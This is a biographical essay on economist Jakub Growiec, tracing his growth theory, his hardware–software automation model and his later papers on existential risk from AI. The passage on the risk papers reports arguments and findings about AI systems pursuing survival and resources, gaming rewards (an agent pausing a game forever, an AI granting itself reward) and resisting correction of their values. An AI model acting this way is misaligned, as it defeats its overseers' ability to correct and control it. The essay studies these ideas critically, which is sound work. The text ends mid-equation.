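# Jakub Growiec: an economist's path from growth theory to the existential risk of AI

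## Education, posts and growth theory in Warsaw and Louvain, 2000–2020

Jakub Growiec is an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics and an advisor at Narodowy Bank Polski (NBP), Poland's central bank. His field is growth theory, which models why output per person rises over decades and centuries. He spent about fifteen years on it before turning to the economics of artificial intelligence, and he now writes about the possibility that AI ends humanity. On his homepage, he puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 85%.

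In Growiec's later work, transformative AI means AI that can do all economically essential cognitive tasks, and so can change growth at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future.

Growth theory and the existential risk of AI meet in an old question about what limits output in the long run. Machines can multiply almost without limit, but as long as production needs people, whether to lift things or to decide things, their number and the capacity of their brains hold it back. Growiec's hardware–software framework, which he developed in the late 2010s, is a way to analyse what happens when machines can do all of this work. Growth might then speed up enormously, but production would no longer depend on people. When he won a national research prize in 2020, NCN (2020) quoted him as hoping that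 his work would help to show whether the world is heading for a long slowdown or for an acceleration up to "so-called technological singularity", the point at which growth becomes too fast for ordinary forecasting.

### Degrees and posts

Growiec took his master's degree in economics at SGH in 2004, with a thesis on dynamic general equilibrium models of growth written under Marek Góra. He also studied mathematics to bachelor's level at Warsaw University from 2002 to 2006. This training shows in his early papers, several of which consist largely of theorems and proofs.

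He then worked on two doctoral theses at once. He began one at SGH in September 2004 under Tomasz Szapiro, later the school's rector. It treated decisions about education, fertility and research as joint causes of growth and of the distribution of income. He wrote the other under Raouf Boucekkine at CORE, the Center for Operations Research and Econometrics at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium, and defended it in public on 24 October 2007 under the title *Essays on Technological Progress and Economic Growth*. He probably received only the Louvain doctorate. His curriculum vitae lists a "Ph.D." for Louvain but only a "Ph.D. thesis" for SGH, and gives a defence date only for Louvain. His profile on RePEc, an open index of economics research, also lists Louvain in 2007 as his terminal degree.

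In May 2013 Growiec received his habilitation, a higher degree that academics in Poland earn after the doctorate for further independent research. It was based on his book about the aggregate production function, which SGH's press had published the year before. In *Recenzja książki Jakuba Growca Zagregowana funkcja produkcji w ekonomii wzrostu gospodarczego*, a review of the book, Sztaudynger (2013) praised its drive for simplicity. He wrote that Growiec complicated a model only when this brought it closer to real production, and that he was open about each model's limits. Growiec became a full professor on 10 March 2020.

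Growiec has worked at SGH since 2004. He belonged to its Institute of Econometrics around 2010, and by 2020 he headed its Department of Quantitative Economics. It is less clear when he began working at the central bank. The earliest trace is a seminar he gave there on 6 January 2009. Two papers in the bank's working paper series followed that year, and an article he submitted to a journal in September 2009 was published with the bank's Economic Institute as his second affiliation. His RePEc profile now lists his affiliation as 70% SGH and 30% the bank. He speaks for himself on AI, and an interview from after the 2020 prize carries a notice that his opinions are not the bank's official position.

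Some of his research at the bank is about Poland itself. With Michał Gradzewicz, Marcin Kolasa, Łukasz Postek and Paweł Strzelecki he used growth accounting to examine why the Polish economy kept growing through the world financial crisis. Growth accounting splits the growth of output into parts:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labor's share × growth of labor) + growth of productivity

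If labor's share is 0.6, a 1% rise in hours worked adds 0.6 percentage points to output growth. Productivity growth is the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain, so estimating it requires an accurate count of hours. A large inflow of migrants makes hours harder to count, and the calculation attributes the output from any hours that official statistics miss to productivity.

In 2020 Strzelecki, Growiec and Robert Wyszyński published a central bank working paper on how much immigration from Ukraine in the 2010s had contributed to Polish growth. The *Review of World Economics* published it in 2022. In 2025 the three published another paper, on what Ukrainian refugees were adding to the economy. Growiec was still working on these ordinary central bank questions well after he had begun to write about extinction.

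### Production functions and what they imply for workers

The habilitation book centers on the production function, a formula that gives output in terms of the inputs used. The simplest useful version has two inputs, capital K (machines and buildings) and labor L. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise capital per worker by σ%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, in which case the scarcer one limits output, and substitutes if σ is above 1.

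A common form keeps σ constant, and economists call it the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on the two inputs it reads

Y = [½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose one unit of each input produces one unit of output, and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is 50%. Capital then grows a hundredfold while labor stays the same. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the outcome is as follows.

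| Elasticity σ | Output after capital rises from 1 to 100 | Labor share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% |
| 1 (the limiting case, known as Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% |

With σ at 0.5, output can never pass 2 however many machines there are, because labor becomes the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to workers. With σ at 2, output has no ceiling and the workers' share of it collapses, although their wage in this example still rises from 0.5 to 2.75 because total output grows so much. This parameter therefore determines both how far machines can raise output and how much of the income people receive, so for a growth theorist much of the economics of AI is an argument about its value.

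Growiec worked on the form of this function for years. A 2013 article in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* offered a microfoundation for the CES function, deriving the economy-wide formula from technology choices made at a lower level. With Jakub Mućk, whose doctorate at SGH he supervised, he later studied production functions in which σ itself varies. EconPapers' *Details about Jakub Growiec* lists 48 citations for the 2013 article and 49 for a 2008 article that proposed a new class of production functions and argued against a standard assumption about technical progress, discussed below.

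### The knife-edge result

Growth theorists have long built their models to produce balanced growth, a path on which output, capital and other quantities grow at constant percentage rates. They have good empirical reason to do so, since income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year for well over a century. But the conditions a model must meet to produce balanced growth are problematic.

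Take a model in which technology A feeds on itself:

dA/dt = 0.02·A^φ, starting from A = 1

The exponent φ captures how far existing knowledge helps people to produce more of it. If φ is exactly 1, technology grows at 2% a year for ever and doubles about every 35 years. For any other value the solution is

A(t) = [1 − 0.02·(φ − 1)·t]^(−1/(φ − 1))

With φ = 1.1, the term in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = 500, so technology becomes infinite in that year. With φ = 0.9, the term grows and technology still rises without limit, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

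| φ | A after 100 years | A after 400 years | Growth rate in year 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 357 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2,981 | 2% |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 9.8 million | 10% |

Before Growiec, the American economist Charles Jones and others had already objected that nobody has a reason to expect φ to be exactly 1, a complaint known as the linearity critique. An older branch of the theory had the same weakness. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that balanced growth in that branch requires technical progress to act only as if it multiplied the number of workers, rather than capital. Growiec's 2008 article disputed this assumption.

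Growiec himself showed that the problem cannot be solved within growth theory as economists practised it. He released a first draft of the argument in 2005, a year after his master's degree. The published version, *Beyond the Linearity Critique* (Growiec, 2007), established that every model able to generate exponential growth must contain a condition of this kind. A companion article in Polish, *Warunki zrównoważonego wzrostu gospodarczego* (Growiec, 2007), applied the argument to other models in the literature. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) extended it from exponential growth to any sufficiently smooth pattern that the economist fixes in advance.

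He used "knife-edge condition" to mean a restriction on parameters for which the set of values satisfying it has an empty interior. This means that arbitrarily close to every value that satisfies the condition, there are values that violate it. The requirement φ = 1 is a knife-edge condition because it picks out a single point on a line, while φ < 1 is not.

The 2010 theorem has a short proof. It starts with a model written as a system of equations F = 0 and assumes that some path of the economy solves the system and follows the chosen pattern. If a tiny constant ε is added to one of the equations, its left-hand side equals ε instead of zero along that path, so the path no longer solves the model. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, every model that produces the pattern has other models arbitrarily close to it for which that path is not a solution.

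This result alone is weaker than it sounds. If dA/dt = 0.02·A becomes dA/dt = 0.02·A + ε, growth is no longer exactly exponential, but its rate still settles down to 2%, and the difference would not worry economists. Growiec therefore added two further theorems. The first shows that a model whose variables grow without bound, or settle down to a steady state, can always be embedded in a wider family in which the slightest change of a parameter opens an infinite gap over time. The second shows that an arbitrarily small change can also alter the kind of behavior in any model with unbounded growth, turning it into one where the economy stays within bounds or one where some variable reaches infinity in finite time. The argument rests mainly on these two theorems, which establish that a destructive change exists for every such model. Whether the actual economy is liable to that particular change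 is an empirical question.

Other economists responded to the general problem in two ways. Some kept exponential growth and looked for the equation in which an exact condition is easiest to believe. Jones placed it in population growth, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Robert Solow, whose model had founded the modern theory, doubted this because birth rates can depend on the size of the population. Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt, and separately Jakob Madsen, found support in the data for placing the condition in the production of knowledge. Other economists stopped treating exponential growth as the standard. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, proposed a broader concept of "regular growth" that also includes paths like the one for φ = 0.9, where growth continues forever at a falling rate. Growiec granted that the conditions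 this requires may be more plausible than φ = 1. His theorem implies only that they are still knife-edge conditions and that generalizing further would introduce others.

With φ = 1.01, the explosion does not arrive until year 5000, and after the first century technology is only 2% above its path for φ = 1. Growiec himself notes that no data set could distinguish the two paths, and a forecast of the next few decades doesn't need to. The result matters for claims about the very long run. A century of steady growth is weak evidence that growth will stay steady forever, because a small change in the model's assumptions can produce either stagnation or explosion. An economist who has proved this will find it hard to argue that the theory rules out a technological singularity.

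### The labor share and its long swings

Textbooks pair balanced growth with the idea that the labor share stays roughly constant. When σ equals 1, the share is constant automatically, as the middle row of the first table shows. Growiec first studied the labor share in Polish firms, in one of his 2009 working papers for the bank. From 2013 he worked on it with Mućk and Peter McAdam, and the European Central Bank published three of their joint papers in its working paper series.

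They cared most about American data. In *O średniookresowych własnościach dynamicznych udziału wynagrodzenia czynników wytwórczych w PKB*, the thesis Growiec supervised, Mućk (2015) documented that the US labor share moves in substantial cycles longer than the standard business cycle, as do output and its main components. Short-run movements would not be very surprising, since wages adjust slowly in a recession. Longer cycles are harder to reconcile with the textbook model, because the labor share is constant in a Cobb–Douglas economy with fixed weights where each input is paid its marginal product. Either the elasticity of substitution σ differs from 1, or technology changes in favor of one input and then the other, or firms' power to set prices and wages shifts over time.

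The three men published *Endogenous labor share cycles* as a working paper in 2015 and in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in 2018. In economics, endogenous cycles arise from the workings of the model itself, without a push from outside. Their survey *Will the "true" labor share stand up?* is about how to measure the share. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and there is no single correct way to divide it, so different conventions give different labor shares. A last paper, *On the optimal labor income share*, is about what the share ought to be.

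This research contributed to the later work on AI more directly than the knife-edge theorems did, because the share of income that goes to people is one of the first things full automation would change. In 2018 Growiec and two of his collaborators on this research, McAdam and Mućk, began a project titled "R&D capital, artificial intelligence and economic growth" for the National Science Center, Poland's funding agency for basic research.

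### Other collaborators, and his standing in 2020

Before 2020 he also wrote with Ingmar Schumacher, a co-author from the Louvain years, on natural resources in production and on how technological opportunity affects growth. He and Christian Groth of the University of Copenhagen, one of the economists behind "regular growth", studied how to add up the human capital (skills and schooling) of people of different ages, and whether the usual wage equations can be used to measure how schooling affects productivity. He worked with Fabio Pammolli and Massimo Riccaboni, who twice invited him to the IMT institute in Lucca, on why firms grow as they do and why their sizes are so unequal. The physicist H. Eugene Stanley co-wrote some of these papers.

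Jakub Growiec did most of his work on social capital, the value that people draw from their ties to others, with Katarzyna Growiec. They found that having more ties to people unlike oneself is associated with higher earnings up to a point, and with lower earnings beyond it.

Growiec's work in this period won two Polish prizes, neither related to AI risk. In 2012 he received the weekly *Polityka*'s scientific award in the social sciences. In 2020 he received the National Science Center's award for the arts, humanities and social sciences, as one of three winners from 53 candidates across all fields. The Center cited his research on technological change and human capital as determinants of growth.

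His view of that risk was then far from what it later became. In *The complexity of civilisation is a sign of development*, an Obserwator Finansowy interview from after the 2020 award, a journalist asked him whether machines that run production by themselves might become dangerous. Growiec agreed that they might, recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, and said that people could not count on switching off something cleverer than they are, because it would see the attempt coming. But he called this "more speculation and science fiction" than research findings, and he thought it highly probable that no general AI with above-human abilities would exist within 20 to 40 years.

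## The hardware–software model and the turn to AI, 2018–2024

Growiec's published work on AI began with economic history. In his 2018 working paper *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, he proposed a single theory of growth for all of human history and used it to examine what digital technology would change. He compared the digital era with the hunter-gatherer, agricultural and industrial eras, and argued that each new era changes which inputs matter in production, speeds up growth and shifts the division of income.

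Growiec shared a 2018 grant with McAdam and Mućk for research on AI and R&D capital (the machines that researchers use). The grant funded the theory he first set out in 2019 in *The Hardware-Software Model*.

### Action and instructions

Economists usually sort inputs into capital and labor, according to whether machines or people supply them. Growiec instead sorts them by whether they provide physical action, which takes energy, or instructions for that action, which are information. All production needs both. Someone who digs a ditch with a spade supplies both muscle and judgment. An excavator replaces the muscle but needs a driver's judgment, and a program that steers the excavator replaces the judgment too. The excavator therefore substitutes for the muscle in labor and complements the judgment, which a model with a single labor input cannot show.

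Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, give the fullest version of the model. They call whatever performs the action hardware, X, and whatever supplies the instructions software, S:

Output = F(X, S), with X = ζN + K and S = A(hN + ψχK)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of workers |
| ζ | Physical work per worker, in the same units as machine work |
| K | Physical capital, including computers |
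| χ | Share of physical capital that is compute (computers, robots and other programmable devices) |
| h | Average skill of workers |
| ψ | Skill of algorithms, meaning how well digital software performs its tasks |
| A | Technological knowledge, the stock of known instructions |

In Growiec's model, hardware and software are complements, and output requires both. Within each, people and machines are substitutes. Hardware includes human physical labor, ζN, while software includes human cognitive work, AhN, as well as AI and other digital software, AψχK. Compute counts as both hardware and software because a computer is a physical device that also runs code. Growiec assumes that software always expands to fill the available compute, because copying a program costs almost nothing.

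The hardware–software model defines mechanization narrowly, as the replacement of human physical work by machines, and automation as the replacement of human cognitive work by digital software. Growiec and his co-authors use this distinction to explain why they call the common reassurance that the Industrial Revolution created as many jobs as it destroyed "false comfort". Mechanization raised the demand for people who think, they argue, so its history doesn't show where people will find work when machines do the thinking.

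Technology A multiplies only software. Growiec argues that a new technology is a better set of instructions, while physical work varies only in amount, not in quality. A more precise tool therefore counts as better instructions, but a machine that moves a bigger load on the same fuel counts as more capital, because somebody has to build it. Physics also limits how efficiently machines can use energy, even for computation, while the number of useful ideas has no known limit.

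In an economy where machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, the formula reduces to F(K, AhN), the textbook model in which progress multiplies only labor. Growiec had disputed that assumption in 2008, but he now had a physical argument for it, at least for the industrial era.

The rule partly results from an accounting choice, though. The energy needed for a given computation has halved about every 18 months over 60 years, and the model counts all of that improvement as capital accumulation.

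### Why human thinking is the bottleneck

If the elasticity of substitution σ between hardware (X) and software (S) is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, output is 2XS/(X + S). An economy with 100 units of hardware and one of software then produces 1.98. Doubling its hardware raises output only to 1.99, while doubling its software instead raises output to 3.92.

As long as people do all the thinking, software can grow only through more people, more skill or better technology. The number of machines can grow much faster, so thinking becomes the scarce input. Growiec told Obserwator Finansowy that the brain's limits might slow growth in the long run, "unless automation is complete".

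In a hypothetical case of complete automation, each unit of capital also carries 0.01 units of digital software that can replace human thinking. Human thinking stays at one unit, technology is fixed, physical labor is negligible, and each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

| Units of capital | Output if only people think | Output if software can replace them | Workers' total pay with such software | Labor share with such software |
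|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 1.92 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 200 | 1.96 | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 2.00 | 398 | 1.96 | 0.5% |

Doubling the number of machines now almost doubles output, because the added machines come with their own instructions. Wages barely change as output grows, so the labor share falls toward zero.

Better technology would help less and less. If A rises a thousandfold in the economy with 10,000 machines, output per machine reaches 1.82. Doubling A from there raises it only to 1.91, and it can never pass 2. At that point software is plentiful and compute is the bottleneck. This is what Growiec means when he predicts that full automation will tie economic growth to the growth of compute.

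### The model as history

Growiec describes the history of growth as a series of such bottlenecks. Before about 1800, people had land and muscles but few machines with their own source of power. Hardware was scarce, so even unlimited knowledge could not have raised output per worker above a fixed ceiling.

Engines removed that ceiling. Machines first replaced physical labor, which lowered its share of income. As capital accumulated, thinking became scarce, and from the late nineteenth century wages and the returns to schooling rose. The digital stage began around 1980, when software started to replace thinking as well. In the model, AI is a second wave of the Digital Revolution, much as electricity was a second wave of the Industrial Revolution. Growiec takes each revolution as given and derives its effects without explaining why it happened.

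His book *Accelerating Economic Growth* (Springer, 2022) extends the story to 200,000 years. Growiec counts five revolutions (cognitive, agricultural, scientific, industrial and digital), each of which opened a new avenue of development and sped up growth. The book also presents his idea of local control maximization, which he uses again in his papers on extinction.

Five events are a small sample to extrapolate from, and the oldest data are poor. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the American funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked whether growth had accelerated steadily over the millennia or jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. He thought the data fitted steady acceleration somewhat better but were too uncertain to settle the matter.

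### Tasks that stay human

The forecast depends on software being able to replace human thinking completely. Growiec examined this condition in *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021), which appeared in the 2022 volume of *Macroeconomic Dynamics*. He modeled a task with two complementary sub-tasks and compared an economy where machines can do only one with an economy where they can do both.

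If one sub-task needs people, everyone eventually moves into it as machines multiply and improve. Human work becomes steadily more valuable, and the labor share rises toward 100%. Without population growth or technology that makes workers more productive, output then hits a ceiling. If machines can do both sub-tasks, the ceiling disappears and the labor share goes to zero. Wages stay constant if people and machines are perfect substitutes within each sub-task. If they are imperfect substitutes with an elasticity of 2, wages grow half as fast as output.

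Growiec illustrated the difference by comparing Kodak, which automated parts of photography and employed about 145,000 people at its peak, with Instagram, which fifteen people founded. In a second, weaker example, he wrote that Amazon, unlike the bookseller Borders, could put a book in a customer's hand "without any human input", but Amazon employs more than a million people, many of them in warehouses.

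The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had given reasons to expect human work to survive automation. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do, and it creates new tasks that at first only people can do. Growiec replied that they were assuming some tasks would still need people, which was the point in question. If machines can do every existing task, and every new one from the start, neither effect helps workers. He conceded that people could keep some employment if inventing new tasks remained human work.

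An objection from the other side is that growth could explode even if some tasks stay human. Growiec's own formula gives this some support. If the elasticity between the sub-tasks is 0.5 and machines already do everything they can, output can still rise almost tenfold when the human part accounts for 10% of the task's value at the outset, and almost a hundredfold when it accounts for 1%. The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes a similar argument, using a later model of Davidson's that caps the share of tasks AI can do. Growiec's bottleneck claim is about where growth ends, so output could still rise a great deal before then.

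He also showed that full automation leads people to stop working, while partial automation draws them into work. But the household in that calculation receives all the income from the machines and stops working because it can afford to. People who own no machines would be in a very different position.

### Four futures

Growiec and colleagues derive four possible futures from the model. What separates them is mainly whether machines can do every essential task.

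| Future | Can machines do every essential task? | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular stagnation | No | Existing knowledge makes new ideas harder to find | Slows down but never quite stops |
| Balanced growth | No | Existing knowledge does not hold research back | 2–3% a year, or slightly more |
| Accelerated growth | Yes | No new kind of hardware arrives | As fast as compute, or 20–30% a year if past trends last |
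| Technological singularity | Yes | A new, far more productive kind of programmable hardware replaces today's | Perhaps another ten times faster, or more |

Balanced growth here also relies on the machines used in research, the subject of the 2018 grant. Growiec's lecture slides *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (2025) show that without these machines, if humans still do some tasks and population is constant, growth fades away except at one exact parameter value. That exception is a knife-edge condition of the sort he had exposed in his early papers.

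The baseline is accelerated growth, a choice based on arguments by writers such as Nick Bostrom and on the beliefs of AI researchers rather than derived from the model. A reader who thinks that some essential tasks will always need people can therefore accept all the model's equations and still expect balanced growth.

The 20–30% figure also comes from outside the model, from the past growth of computing power. In the model, the growth rate of capital equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. An economy that saves a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year must produce 1.2 units of output per unit of capital to grow at 25%. Rich economies today produce roughly a third of a unit. Past growth in computing power also owed much to better chips, and Growiec expects physical limits to end that kind of improvement at some point. The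 forecast of faster growth is therefore better supported than the specific figure.

In a 2021 report on accelerating growth, Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the world economy, and judged it plausible by 2100 but "far from certain". He thanked Growiec as one of six people who had reviewed drafts in depth. In Davidson's mechanism, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and raise output further. Growiec's baseline has a similar loop, but growth levels off at a constant rate because ideas cannot improve hardware. If technology could improve hardware without limit, full automation would bring explosive growth in his model too, as the slides show.

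Acemoglu's best-known estimate, from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that firms would profitably hand to AI in that time, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The arithmetic is reasonable for a small change. The apparent conflict with Growiec's model comes from the share of tasks, which is an input to the calculation and which the two economists would disagree about. If AI takes over only 5% of tasks, Growiec's model does not predict a great acceleration either. Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast based on how far AI will spread in a decade, so it has little bearing on what would happen if AI could do everything.

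### The test on American data

Growiec applied the model to US data for 1968–2019 with Julia Jabłońska of SGH and Aleksandra Parteka of Gdańsk University of Technology, who led the 2021–24 grant behind the work. A first version, *Hardware and Software over the Course of Long-Run Growth* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2023), came out in September 2023. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the 2024 paper.

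National statistics do not separate physical from cognitive work, so the three economists had to construct all four inputs. For labor, they used O*NET, a database of almost 1,000 American occupations. They scored how manual each occupation is from items such as manual dexterity and operating vehicles, treated the remainder as cognitive, and combined the scores with survey data on hours worked. For capital, they counted structures as pure hardware and intellectual property as pure software. They divided 25 categories of equipment between hardware and software according to who uses them, assuming that more manual jobs use tools with a larger share of hardware, an assumption they call tentative.

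The baseline fixes the content of each occupation at one point in time. An alternative version lets that content change, using West German evidence on how jobs had evolved since the 1970s.

| Annual averages, 1968–2019 | Baseline | Job content changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Growth of hardware | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Technical progress assumed within software | 1.5% | 0.7% |
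| Contribution of human cognitive work to GDP growth | 1.13 points | 1.14 points |
| Contribution of digital software | 0.75 points | 1.28 points |
| Contribution of physical capital | 0.64 points | 0.34 points |
| Contribution of human physical labor | 0.17 points | −0.11 points |

GDP grew by 2.71% a year. In the baseline, human cognitive work contributed most to this growth, followed by digital software. Over the period, the machines' share of software rose by 88% and their share of hardware by 60%. Automation pulled ahead after the early 2000s.

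The main finding, that software grew faster than hardware, is weaker than it looks in the baseline. The authors assume technical progress of 1.5% a year and count all of it as software. Without this assumption, software would have grown by only about 2.0% a year, against 1.8% for hardware. The assumption also accounts for about half of the contribution of human cognitive work. In the alternative version, a large gap between software and hardware growth remains without the assumption, but that version applies German trends to American jobs and extends them beyond the years the German data cover.

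The authors set the elasticities at 0.83 between hardware and software and 0.36 between human cognitive work and digital software. They calibrated these values rather than estimating them statistically. They chose seven parameters so that the model roughly matched average GDP growth, the average labor share and the 10% pay premium for cognitive work, and ruled out values that made the labor share or the premium swing implausibly. Other combinations might fit about as well.

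If the estimate of 0.36 is roughly right, people and software complemented each other throughout those fifty years, as they should under partial automation. The forecast of acceleration requires this number to rise above 1, and data from a partly automated economy cannot show whether it will. In the simplest version of Growiec's model of sub-tasks, firms leave the second sub-task to people until machines are productive enough to be worth using. Until then, wages and the labor share follow the same path whether or not machines could do the work. A rising labor share would therefore not prove that people are safe from replacement, and full automation would appear in the figures only once it was under way.

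### From growth to risk

During this work, Growiec was spending more time with people who study AI itself. He was one of 19 fellows in the Intercontinental Academia's program on intelligence and artificial intelligence, which met online and in Paris in 2021 and in Belo Horizonte in 2022. In March 2024 he presented the model at a conference in Asilomar, California, on the economics of transformative AI.

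Growiec could not use the model to judge whether such growth would be good for anyone. He and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that it was too simple to help answer questions about existential risk or about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals agree with lasting human well-being.

Growiec described his change of mind in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a post introducing the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. He wrote that studying growth had led him to AI as perhaps the strongest future source of growth. Partly through reading the forum, he had then concluded that this growth "will most likely no longer benefit humanity", and he was now switching to existential risk. He said the paper's forecasts for jobs and the labor share assumed that misaligned AI would not cause an existential catastrophe first.

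## Modelling extinction: the papers on existential risk, 2023–2026

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 6 July, Growiec submitted a manuscript to a Lithuanian journal about the risk that AI ends humanity. The published version, *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024), opens with GPT-4, and the submission date is the best available evidence of when he changed subject.

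In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec partly credited his reading on LessWrong for his change of mind. In the interview after his 2020 prize, he had acknowledged the danger but thought such AI unlikely within 20 to 40 years. In the 2024 paper, he expected transformative AI in one to four decades. He cited a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047, whereas experts before GPT-4 had forecast about 2060. GPT-4 probably led him to revise his timeline, while his reading on LessWrong changed his view of the outcome. He summed up his old attitude to growth as "the more, the better" on a slide in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026).

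### The 2024 paper

Growiec described transformative AI as a filter, after which civilization either grows much faster or vanishes. The risk depends on the probability that somebody builds such a system and the probability that its goals conflict with human well-being.

He put the first probability close to one unless policy changes, for economic reasons. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading firm tends to take most of the market, which here could be the whole economy. The winner would also choose the goals of a system that shapes everyone's future. A laboratory might therefore keep racing even if it expected the result to be dangerous, because it would fear a rival's system more. If several laboratories can each release such a system, the least cautious one decides whether everyone is exposed to it.

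Growiec relied on alignment researchers for the second probability, and they mostly regard misalignment as the default. He added that more computing power makes AI more capable but does not solve alignment.

His own contribution was to answer economic objections to spending money on the problem. Some critics say that concern for the far future takes money from today's poor. Others call it "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every other consideration. Growiec replied to both that the danger is near. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 20 years away keeps 55% of its weight, while the same loss 200 years away keeps a quarter of one percent. Even people who care little about distant generations therefore have reason to prevent the nearer loss. The reply is sound if the risk is near and large, but his evidence that it is came from other people's forecasts.

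At the time, he recommended regulation, slower progress and public money for safety research, but not a ban on all AI research. He wrote that a ban would give up the best possible future and probably wouldn't last. He supported a pause only later.

### Local control maximization

Growiec draws on Nick Bostrom to explain why an AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous rather than just useless. A machine built to cure a disease cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, and it will do better with more resources, more efficient methods and better technology. The same is true of a machine built to make paperclips. Growiec calls the pursuit of survival, resources, efficiency and technology "local control maximization", meaning that capable agents try to increase control over their surroundings whatever their final goals. The known exceptions are trivial, such as a program whose goal is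 best served by switching itself off at once.

He supports this with an analogy to human evolution, calling humans "a first instance of advanced intelligence with misaligned goals". Natural selection favored whatever helped organisms to reproduce, but the humans it produced pursue goals of their own. About 70,000 years ago people began to accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next, and they have since changed the world far faster than evolution could change them. AI developers now select programs for performance on useful tasks, and Growiec thinks they may lose control of these programs in the same way.

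The analogy with evolution is good evidence that selecting agents by their results doesn't guarantee they will want those results, as contraception shows. It gives much less support to local control maximization. Evolution selected directly for staying alive and finding food, so the fact that animals have these drives is no evidence that any goal would lead to them, and developers mostly select for other things.

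Developers can also test a system, examine its workings, retrain it or decide not to release it. Growiec concedes that evolution involved no alignment research, but replies that AI may come to work so much faster than its makers that they can no longer correct it. That claim is about AI, and it needs support other than the analogy with evolution.

Experiments on AI bear more directly on Growiec's claim that AI would seek power. He cites programs that exploited flaws in their instructions, including one that paused an Atari game forever to avoid losing. These examples show that AI can pursue the wrong goals, but not that it seeks power. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found evidence closer to his claim when they observed Anthropic's model Claude resisting a change to its values.

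### A tree of outcomes

Growiec and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business then put extinction into a growth model. Poland's National Science Center paid for the work through a grant titled "Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?"

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts:

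p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

| Term | Probability that |
|---|---|
| p1 | transformative AI arrives within a chosen period |
| p2 | it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives |
| p3 | its goals are misaligned, if it takes over |
| p4 | it is not corrigible, meaning that it will not accept correction, if its goals are aligned at first |

If all four probabilities are one half, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, so p(doom) is about 19%. The second path covers the possibility that an AI shares human goals when it takes over but causes a disaster later, after circumstances or people's understanding of their own interests have changed.

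The two economists chose values for the four numbers that roughly reproduce well-known people's p(doom) estimates, but stress that these values are only their own illustrations. The values for Yoshua Bengio, who puts p(doom) at 20%, imply a 6% chance of "cornucopia", a takeover by an AI that stays aligned. Those for Elon Musk, whose estimate is 10–20%, imply a p(doom) of 15% but a 65% chance of cornucopia. People with similar p(doom) estimates can therefore disagree widely about how likely the other outcomes are.

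Growiec and Prettner distinguish five ways in which a takeover could end badly.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Indifference | The AI gives no weight to human consumption or survival and takes resources that people need |
| Too narrow a goal | It pursues a measure of human well-being that leaves out something essential |
| Too wide a goal | Its measure also counts things that do people no good |
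| Mounting side effects | Growth slowly raises the risk of a catastrophe, and the AI does not respond |
| Breakdown | The AI stops working, and people cannot run the economy it has built |

The fourth builds on work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on economies that people still control. As such an economy gets richer, people spend more on safety, so the risk can rise for a time and then fall. An AI whose goals had been fixed before anyone noticed the danger might never make that correction. The fifth could happen if the AI found a way to give itself its reward without doing the work.

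The tree leaves out partial outcomes. Every misaligned takeover ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a world without a takeover carries no AI risk. The tree also makes the largest gains depend on a takeover. In Growiec's hardware–software model of growth, production requires managerial, political and military decisions, among other tasks. If people keep making those decisions, human judgment remains the bottleneck and growth cannot explode. But Growiec's formula for partial automation allows output to rise a long way before a small human task holds it back. Keeping people in charge may therefore reduce growth less than he and Prettner assume, which would make risking a takeover less attractive.

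### How much risk is worth taking

The central calculation concerns an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between a world without a takeover and a risky one with it. The planner values consumption C according to

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), or u(C) = ln C when θ = 1

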